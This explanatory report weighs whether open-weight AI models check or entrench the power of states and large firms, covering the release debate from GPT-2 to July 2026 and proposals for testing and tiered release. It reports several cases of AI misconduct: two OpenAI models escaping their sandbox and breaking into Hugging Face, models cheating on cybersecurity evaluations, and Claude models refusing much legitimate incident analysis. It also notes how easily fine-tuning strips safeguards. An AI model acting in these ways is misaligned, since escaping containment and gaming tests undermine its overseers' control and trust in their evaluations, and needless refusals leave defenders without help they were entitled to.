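# AI and the concentration of power in states and large firms, and whether open models make them more accountable

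## Open models, power and accountability explained

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Since 2019, developers, governments and researchers have argued about whether to release such models, and the debate has widened to include questions of power. Some worry most about states and large companies using AI to watch people and make decisions about them that nobody can contest, and they tend to see open models as a counterweight. Others worry most about what criminals, terrorists or hostile governments could do with a capable model that its developer can no longer recall. Many people share both worries but disagree about which danger is larger.

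### How a model is made and run

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, a network of simple processing units works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, and train it to refuse harmful requests.

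Training produces a very long list of numbers, the connection strengths, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Running a model, or inference, means using its weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Both training and inference need compute, the computing capacity that chips and data centres supply. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it.

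A model's developer is the organisation that trains it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it on people or tasks. One company can be both, but often a bank, a hospital or a ministry deploys a model that another organisation developed, and a person the system rejects may never have heard of the developer.

A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner. Customers use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The developer can monitor those requests, block an account, and change or retire the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of this control. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, described three consequences. Outsiders can adapt the model in ways the developer did not plan,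 such as training it on a minority language or removing its safeguards. The developer cannot track who uses the model or take it back, because people who have downloaded it can pass it on. And users can run it on their own machines, so a hospital need not send patient records to a technology company, but nobody outside can monitor misuse. Users also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, as NTIA noted, but the developers of those models can respond.

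Openness is a matter of degree. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely to itself. Midjourney offers its image generator only through its own interface. Anthropic offers Claude 4 through an API, and OpenAI offers GPT-5 through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. Meta and DeepSeek let users download the weights of Llama 4 and R1.

People often call models of that last sort "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. It also requires the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Llama does not qualify, because its licence is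 restrictive and Meta withholds the training code. The distinction matters for scrutiny, because someone with only the weights can test how a model behaves but may be unable to tell where the behaviour came from. Reading the source code of ordinary software explains much of what a program does. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) points out that no part of an AI system is quite equivalent to source code, because data, code, weights and hardware together shape the system's behaviour.

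### Power over whom

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people make a growing share of the decisions that bind others and face weaker checks. AI can contribute to this in three relationships, and people in the debate do not always say which one they mean.

The *International AI Safety Report* notes that AI systems that help a government analyze vast amounts of data could also be used for surveillance and social control. Most of the work of monitoring a population used to be reading the collected data, which a model can now do.

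Firms hold power over customers and markets. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says one possible benefit of open models is that more people could use and develop AI without relying on a handful of rich technology companies. A business that builds its product on a closed model depends on the model's owner, who sets the price and terms and can withdraw the model.

States and firms also hold power over each other. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from a Washington think tank, considers the Pentagon as a customer. A model in a defence system needs retuning as conditions change, and other contractors will struggle to do that work if the model is closed. The brief compares this to aircraft maintenance. The US Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper for a helicopter programme worth nearly $70 billion, and chose a supplier that would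 hand over the full technical data for repairs. Governments can also put pressure on firms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry in the interest of national defence, to regulate commercial developers.

Fixing one of these relationships can leave another unchanged or make it worse. For example, a security ministry that downloads an open-weight model no longer depends on a supplier, but the country's residents gain nothing from this and lose any limits the supplier might have placed on the ministry.

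### What accountability consists of

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens argues in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that "accountability" has become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposes a narrow definition for checking whether accountability exists in a given case. He defines it as a relation between an actor, such as an official, agency or company, and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor is obliged, formally or informally, to inform the forum about its conduct and to explain and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

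Scholars disagree about the last part, the possibility of consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough, while Bovens holds that an actor who cannot be sanctioned is merely volunteering information. He interprets "consequences" broadly, to include fines, a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who cannot compel anybody may still prompt a parliament with that power to act.

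On this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be public without any particular body examining it. Suppose a city welfare office uses an open-weight model to pick out benefit claims for fraud investigation. A university group downloads the same weights and finds that the model gives higher risk scores to people who have moved house often. This finding is valuable but incomplete, because the researchers do not know what data the office feeds in or what score triggers an investigation. A claimant whose payments have stopped also needs the office to be required to explain why it relied on the score, and a tribunal that can question the office, make a ruling and have the money restored. Without these, the office faces bad press at most. Conversely, a court that can order the office and its supplier to produce records could hold them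 to account even if the model were closed.

AI also makes it harder to assign responsibility. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits a list of barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, drew up for computers in 1996. One is the problem of "many hands", which is that when many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who is at fault for a harm. In the welfare example, it could be the developer, whoever fine-tuned the model, the contractor who installed it, the office that set the threshold or the caseworker who trusted the score. Open weights add more contributors, and the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model and causes harm with it.

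### The release debate, 2019 to 2026

The argument over release began in February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters that is weak by today's standards. The company feared fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam, so it withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It published only a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of full size. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the model. Several did, in whole or in part. According to CSET, one of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of the company.

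OpenAI meanwhile released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* explained that survey respondents had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, but after nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This does not show whether the caution was needless or worked, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

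In February 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried a middle way between open and closed release by giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. Within weeks, CyberScoop reported, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan and copies spread across the internet. Meta's approval process then did little to limit who could get the model. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reports that the leak intensified the debate between advocates of open and closed research, and that Meta said it would continue with open research. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risk. Their letter, which Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) published, listed spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment.

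Both sides became more entrenched over the following year. CSET quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who considered closed systems that mediate everyone's information considerably more dangerous than "any imagined catastrophe" from open ones. It contrasts his view with that of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, which argued that the risks of releasing some highly capable models in the near future might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because LeCun was discussing short-term dangers and the institute was discussing models that did not yet exist.

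In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. Biden's executive order had commissioned the study, which drew 332 public comments. NTIA judged the models by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already allow. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore advised the government to gather evidence, measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access. NTIA acknowledged that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous ability. Since nobody can recall released weights, monitoring could then protect the public only from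 the next model. The *International AI Safety Report* also notes that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large total risk.

The question stopped being mainly an American one in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of tests. During the 2024 debate, CSIS had asked whether Chinese open models would replace American ones if the American models disappeared from the market, and R1 was a strong candidate. In August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight models since GPT-2. The *International AI Safety Report*, using evidence from before December 2025, estimated that closed models had reached the level of the best open-weight models less than a year earlier. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* cites a count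 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which more than half of the large general models commercially available in 2025 were open-weight. The count does not measure how much people used them.

AI companies argued publicly about open weights in July 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists an industry letter defending open weights on 24 July, a reply from Anthropic on 27 July, and an appeal on 28 July by 1,324 employees of frontier companies, which build the most capable models. The employees asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, a separate issue from whether weights should be open.

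### Three questions and four positions

The dispute depends on a judgement about whether surveillance and unaccountable decisions by governments and big companies are a larger danger than misuse of models that anyone can download. It also depends on two questions of fact: who can build capable models, and whether open models help outsiders hold the powerful to account in practice.

Four positions recur in the answers, and some people hold more than one of them.

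- Concentrated control is the larger danger, so capable models should be widely available and not in the keeping of a few firms and states.
- Developers should test models for dangerous capabilities before release, because they cannot take open weights back.
- Open weights leave corporate power where it is, since the same large companies still own the data centres, the chips and the routes to customers.
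- AI could let a small group rule without wide support, once machines can do the work for which rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers.

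## The view that concentrated control is the larger danger

In May 2023 a group of AI executives and researchers signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that the greatest risks have usually come from the people who control a technology and use it to gain power and wealth. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do anything a rogue AI system might do, and much sooner. They worried about existing systems in the hands of power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations, and noted that the executives who had signed were also proposing rules that would cement their own position.

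People who hold this view often see open-weight models as part of the solution, for four independent reasons. Large actors already have the data and the force to act on a model's output. Secrecy hides a model's faults from outsiders. When everyone relies on a few closed models, a single failure affects everyone. And people who run a model themselves need nobody's permission and leave no record with a provider.

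### Data and force

Many governments have for years held records of what people say and where they go, and they have police to act on whatever a model detects in those records. A large company similarly holds its customers' data and can close their accounts. A private citizen with the same model has no camera network or police force, so the model adds far less to what that citizen can do to anyone else.

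The danger of concentrated control is a stronger reason to worry about large actors than to publish model weights, because a ministry can download the weights as easily as a citizen can, and it keeps its data and its police. Supporters of release answer that powerful states will get capable models anyway, so publication mainly changes what everyone else has. Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) offers some support for this answer. It describes AI as a crucial tool of repression that gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also finds that activists use AI to organise and that autocrats now struggle to hide corruption. The answer is weaker for a poor state whose police could not build a good model or buy one without conditions.

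### Faults that outsiders cannot see

The early case for releasing models was more about research than about preventing tyranny. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had not released. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Connor Leahy, a founder who had earlier replicated GPT-2, said he wanted academics to be able to study such models "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

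EleutherAI set out its reasons for release in *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021). It argued that some safety research, such as work on how a model arrives at its answers, requires the weights, and that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. It also argued that withholding the weights would achieve little, because OpenAI's paper had already shown how simple GPT-3 was to build. EleutherAI estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when the paper came out, and it listed six other large models that well-funded organisations had already built. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and assumed that those actors could pay for their own models. In its view, hiding the technology was therefore "security through obscurity", which leaves the underlying weakness in place.

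Those percentages are guesses, and the argument depends heavily on the second one. A release gives the worst actors nothing new if they are rich, but it could give a small group without money a model capable of enormous harm. EleutherAI did not need to settle this question in 2021, because GPT-3 had already been in use for a while without catastrophe. It also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Its argument therefore did not support publishing every model, and its reassurance about GPT-3 does not apply to a much stronger one.

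Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered 1,821 signatures, called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Its signatories granted that people can abuse open models, but held that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They wanted independent research, lower barriers for new developers, and tools for regulators to monitor large AI systems.

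The last of these comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a regulator can question a company and act on the answer. The signatories included critics of the industry, such as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, as well as people with a stake in open models, such as Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral. They said they disagreed about how to manage and release open-source AI. The statement therefore shows wide support for transparency, but it does not show that all 1,821 signatories supported publishing weights.

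The secrecy argument also has a weakness that neither group resolved. A regulator with the legal power to inspect a closed model could look for faults without anyone publishing the weights. Publication helps more where no regulator would invite a researcher to inspect the model, or where the regulator serves the government. How much such a researcher can learn from weights alone is a separate factual question.

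### Howard and the two classes of access

In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-author of the May reply, used the argument against proposed rules for frontier models. A group of researchers, many with ties to OpenAI and Google, had proposed safety standards and possibly a licence to develop such models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) warned that rules like these would undo the Enlightenment's commitment to spreading education, the vote and knowledge widely.

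Howard argues that, as with a computer or a pen, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the full model and allow only a narrow service, such as a chat window. But people inside the company keep the full model, which they can retrain for any purpose and use to build better ones. If AI becomes extremely powerful, their advantage will be enormous, and the company also knows far more than the government trying to regulate it. Everyone else who wants power then tries to get the full model too. Howard put the cost of training one at about $100 million, which even the smallest company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest could afford. Others could steal the weights or bribe someone for them. A licensing board would decide who may build the most powerful technology on the planet, and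 might become the most powerful group of all.

Two of these claims seem to conflict. If weights are so easy to steal and so many organisations can afford to train a model, control will not stay concentrated for long. Howard answers that the "haves" would include big companies, governments and organised crime, while the "have-nots" would be the people who obey the rules. The worry is coherent, but it describes a gap between organisations and the public more than a monopoly. It also assumes that the full model is much more useful than the service. That is probably true for a company that wants to build a better model, but the difference may hardly matter to a small business answering its post.

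Howard would regulate how models are used but not how they are developed because, he argues, a model cannot cause harm until somebody uses it. He would make people who deploy AI in risky settings liable for the results, and require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure. These proposals would improve accountability considerably for both open and closed models.

The claim that development is harmless has held up less well. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The intrusion was inadvertent. Howard could reply that running a model in a sandbox is already a use, but then rules about use would have to cover what developers do with models internally.

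### The industry letter of July 2026

By 2026 some of the world's largest companies were making a version of this argument. "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" appeared on 24 July, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. It urged American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute. It also asked them not to treat distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, as theft in itself.

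Most of the letter is about business. It argues that open weights let a company or university build on an advanced model without paying frontier prices for every task. They also create rivalry among developers, chip makers and cloud providers, which keeps the gains from being "concentrated in a few hands", and let customers keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. These arguments about competition may well be right, but the customer who can switch suppliers and the claimant whom that customer's software has rejected are different people. The letter never uses the words "accountability" or "surveillance", and it cites the US military's reliance on open-source software as a success.

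Its safety argument is that closed models can suffer breaches, misuse and faults that outsiders cannot detect, and that if a country relies on a few of them, each failure spreads widely. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but reply that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. The Hugging Face break-in is a real example of this need. According to Brookings, the company first asked Anthropic's Claude models to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

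One case cannot show that open models help defenders more than attackers on balance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes that they necessarily do (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*). Open weights also don't always remove a single point of failure. If thousands of products are built on one popular open model, they may all inherit the same flaw, and the model's developer cannot force anyone to install a corrected version.

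The list of signatories grew quickly and came to include leading developers of closed models. The first published version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 names, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Mozilla and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The same day, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, led the market in closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. But OpenAI signed within about a day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has about 270 names and adds Google, Amazon, SpaceX and EleutherAI, but not Anthropic or Oracle.

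Four of the five best-known hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres, signed a letter warning about technology in too few hands. They benefit from open models because most organisations that want to run a large one must rent or buy the hardware. Nvidia sells chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out servers, whichever model the customer picks. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) describes the same commercial logic in China, where companies give models away to sell the products around them and benefit from users' dependence. OpenAI and Google can also support the letter while keeping their best models closed, because it is a request for governments to hold back and obliges no company to release anything.

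Self-interest does not make the argument false, and Mozilla's reasons for signing were different. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, explains that Mozilla does not always agree with the other signatories but believes in the letter's substance. He cites Mozilla's finding that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the revenue. If that is right, open models already save their users a lot of money. But the signatures suggest that the largest companies do not expect to lose much power to open weights, which should lower confidence in the letter's claim that open weights disperse power. The main objection to the whole view is that owning the infrastructure may matter more than owning the model.

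Palantir is the most awkward name on the list because it sells data analysis software to armies, police forces and immigration agencies. The promise in the letter that customers will control their own models and run them wherever they like would give that control to these agencies, among other customers, but not to the people in their databases.

Independent writers have made the case about power more directly. An essay published in 2024 by Chatham House, a London think tank, called concentration of power a fundamental AI risk and argued that governments should pursue decentralisation as a goal in itself, much as they pursue antitrust policy. It conceded that customers of AI services indirectly pay an even smaller set of cloud companies. Brookings likewise warned that a few dominant closed providers could capture their regulators. Competition helps accountability here because a regulator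 can more easily confront one company among many than a company the country cannot do without.

### Dissidents who cannot trust a provider

Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, bases his case for open models on privacy and access rather than market share. His November 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, begins with an imagined dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who is alone, has one night to plan a protest, and cannot finish without AI. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company that can read them, and a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. Closed services also tend to require a bank card, which many people under authoritarian rule do not have. An open-weight model on her own machine sends nothing to anyone. Gladstein concludes that open weights are "the only way"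 a dissident can use AI without leaking information to the regime.

There is some evidence for the first step, that activists need AI. Gladstein's Human Rights Foundation has worked with dozens of rights advocates, who have built tools to help the families of jailed dissidents and to communicate when the internet goes down. These reports come from the organisation that trained the advocates, and they do not show how any government responded. Not all of the tools depend on open weights. In 2026, *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #7* described the latest closed models as a real leap in capability, though it advised activists to weigh the loss of privacy.

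The claim about providers is sound, since a company's promise not to look at users' data is only as reliable as the company and the courts with authority over it. The danger varies by case, because the police in Bangkok, for example, still have to get the data from an American company.

"The only way" is too strong. A year earlier, Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025) had described three ways to use AI more privately:

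- A proxy mixes one person's questions with those of other users and passes them to a closed model. Some proxies take Bitcoin, which gets round the bank card. The user is partly anonymous, but the provider still sees the questions.
- A secure enclave is sealed hardware that processes encrypted questions so that the model's provider cannot read them. In December 2025 such services offered only open models.
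- A model on the user's own device works without an internet connection and gives the most privacy, but personal hardware can run only smaller and weaker models.

Open weights make two of the three possible, so Gladstein is right that they matter a great deal here. But the enclave brings back some of the dependence he wants to escape, because its operator can close the service and a government can block it.

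Gladstein concedes that although anyone can run a small model on a phone, such models "aren't powerful enough to run the personal agents that activists need". An agent here is a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks, such as building a website or contacting people. Running a model locally, the most private option, is therefore suited mainly to less demanding work. In June 2026 Gladstein reported a middle option, about $4,500 of equipment that could run a model for a dozen people and was extremely useful for research. The foundation's trainees, however, were using a hosted model with a private mode, and some beginners started on closed frontier models with harmless projects. He expects the local option to keep getting cheaper, which seems likely, though activists will also want whatever the larger models can do by then.

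Running a model locally leaves no record with the provider, but the police may still seize the laptop and its files, and an agent that sends messages or searches the web leaves traces elsewhere. Gladstein also writes that no one can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face, but a government can block the site, although people who already have the weights can pass them on. He reports that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, and that open weights "almost lost their loudest champion" when Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, briefly resigned. The open-weights movement has not dispersed power very far if it depends so much on one company and the person who runs it.

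Even so, this is the best argument for open models as a check on the state. Although open models do not make a government answer to the journalists and election monitors who would hold it to account, they do protect those people without requiring the government's cooperation or a company's goodwill.

The same privacy protects a secret police force that runs its own model. A closed developer can cut off abusers only if they are its customers. Krikorian therefore plays down what it can do, saying the people Amodei fears "were never customers", but some of them were. The foundation's December 2025 newsletter describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including government agencies. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) want frontier companies to help curb such misuse by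 governments that repress people abroad. Companies cannot do this when a government runs a downloaded copy of a model.

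## The view that dangerous capabilities should be tested before release

On 27 July 2026, three days after the industry letter, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants governments to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He wrote that whether open models pose an increased risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

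### Amodei's two fears

Amodei's larger fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more deeply. He also fears, to a lesser degree, that somebody will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or biological attack, or that the model will have serious alignment problems, meaning that it acts on aims its developers did not intend.

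He therefore agrees with many supporters of open models that concentrated power is the larger danger, but he denies that open weights affect it much. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army for drones and the Ministry of State Security for surveillance. A ban on American firms using other Chinese models would not affect such a model.

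This argument is convincing for China, which can train its own models. It is less convincing for a poorer dictatorship that cannot, because a model it can download for free makes Amodei's larger fear more likely to come true.

His statement also covers only part of Howard's concern, which is about both the company that owns the model and the government that licenses it, in any country. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that, because Anthropic sells models to US government and defence customers, its objection is to capability in "the wrong state's hands", not in state hands generally. The law firm accepts that this may be correct as American policy but says it is not a safety argument.

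### Why release changes the risk

Amodei says an open-weight model may carry a higher risk of misuse than a closed one because guardrails are hard to apply, its use is hard to monitor, and the developer cannot withdraw it. NTIA had listed much the same differences in 2024.

*Beyond the Binary*, a report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, notes that removing a model's safeguards takes little money or effort. It adds that well-meaning users can weaken them by accident while fine-tuning the model for something else, and that standard tests often fail to detect the change.

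The difficulty of monitoring also protects Gladstein's imagined dissident. No downloadable model can hide her questions from its provider and still let the provider notice a user asking about nerve agents.

The most important argument for testing before release is that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to allow for fine-tuning methods that nobody has invented yet. This means a test that finds no dangerous capabilities today offers less reassurance about an open model than about a closed one.

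Amodei uses biology as his example of how wide access could help attackers more than defenders. A capable model might let somebody quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic-level virus, while a defence takes years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The letter's case rests mainly on cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can often repair software in days. Both sides could be right about their own example, which is a good reason to test for each danger separately.

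### What the three measures would do

Amodei proposes to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety testing of capable models. He relies on the first two measures to hold back an authoritarian government, because testing before release cannot catch a model that its owner never releases. The tests are meant to address misuse and misalignment, and would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks.

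Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since an engineered pandemic would harm China too. Rivals can cooperate on one danger while competing on others, but Amodei is asking for China's cooperation while also calling for a policy meant to keep China behind.

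Without that cooperation, a testing law would restrict American developers of open models but not developers elsewhere. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, described it as rivalling the best American models. If a foreign developer publishes an equally dangerous model a few months after an American test blocks one, the test will have achieved little more than a delay. The delay could be valuable if defenders use it to prepare, but this is a much smaller benefit than preventing the capability from being released at all.

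Waiting until release to test a model may also be too late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability, for which the company had reduced their refusals. According to Mishcon de Reya, they reached the internet through a flaw in a proxy for software packages, and OpenAI did not identify them for around ten days. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for closer examination of models before companies deploy them internally as well as externally, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). That would cover more of the danger, although the first test would still carry some risk.

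The tests are imperfect. According to Forlini, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it had tested had tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. A model that cheats may score well without having the skill being tested, so evaluators need to examine how it got its answers.

### Tiered release

In 2023, before the 2026 dispute, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI made the academic case for holding back some weights. They also looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving outside researchers controlled access.

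Özcan and colleagues develop this into a system of tiers, in which a model becomes more widely available as its developer shows that wider access is safe. The steps are roughly these:

1. Government AI safety institutes work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure to describe particular threats, write tests for them and set thresholds. Security agencies can contribute classified knowledge.
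2. Before release, the developer assesses the model against those standards. It could present the result as a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about safety to the evidence for them.
3. If the risk is low, the developer publishes the weights. The proposal expects this to remain appropriate for most systems, and it does not require anyone to withdraw existing models.
4. If the model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, only vetted researchers may download it, much as UK Biobank shares health data with approved scientists. Others might use it in a sandbox, where they can run experiments without receiving the weights.
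5. If no form of release is safe, the developer does not release the model.

Better watermarking, methods for tracing models, or safeguards that survive fine-tuning could let developers move a model into a more open tier. One approach adds layers of defence that resist tampering, and another, called unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. Both are at an early stage.

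The proposal responds to an inconsistency. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general capability index. General benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, so the higher score does not show that R1 was dangerous. But no common standard required the two companies to run the same tests or publish comparable results.

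The tier for vetted researchers looks fragile after the LLaMA leak, because a leak from a single approved laboratory would permanently turn restricted access into open access. A sandbox avoids this, but its operator can watch researchers and shut them out, so they have much less independence than they would with a download.

Setting the thresholds also requires judgement. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on biological misuse. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and found that these could not create pandemic pathogens on their own. RAND, an American research organisation, warned that general language models were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both agreed that making a weapon still required a lot of human expertise, but the first report might lead a government to keep monitoring the risk, while the second might lead it to intervene.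 Whoever sets the thresholds will have to choose between such readings, and so will determine who gets access to the model.

The proposal acknowledges that as models improve, the strongest may fall outside every safe tier, "leaving most of the world without access to them". Howard warned of this kind of division, which a tiered system could make official.

### Whether testing rules would entrench large firms

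Critics of testing call it regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, is one of these critics, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Testing can favor large firms because a thorough test takes money and time, which a company with billions in revenue can spare more easily than a small open-source team.

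Holding open and closed models to the same testing standard would also block more open releases. The developer of a closed model can pass by showing that its filters and monitoring contain a dangerous ability. The developer of an open model has to assume that users will remove the safeguards, so it must show that the ability is absent or very hard to recover. Supporters of testing can fairly reply that the risks are different, but the outcomes would still be unequal even though the procedure is neutral.

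Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture by proposing to exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure, and adds that AI companies should not set the threshold alone. American lawmakers have also drafted exemptions, though often based on size. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would place duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, summarises the FRONTIER Act, which uses thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, and provides for licensed outside verifiers.

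These exemptions conflict with the purpose of testing. A revenue threshold protects small firms, but it would exempt a small laboratory that used distillation to build a model near the frontier. A capability threshold would cover that laboratory, which might not be able to afford the tests. A government institute could run them at public expense, which would relieve the laboratory of much of the cost, but testing would still delay the release.

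Organisations with no models to sell also support mandatory tests. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen signed the September letter that ARI published. The signatories asked Congress to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits, because they do not trust AI companies to write their own rules. Their support makes it hard to dismiss the whole idea as an industry scheme. Regulatory capture can still happen later, when officials who need technical advice turn to the few companies able to give it.

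### Commercial interests and OpenAI's position

Closed developers stand to gain from restrictions on open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public and that plentiful open models could reduce their profit margins. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his aim. Mandatory tests would also burden Anthropic. Amodei's proposal on distillation would serve the company more directly by stopping rivals from training on Claude's answers. Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint about distillation hard to reconcile with the lawsuits accusing AI companies of training on pirated books.

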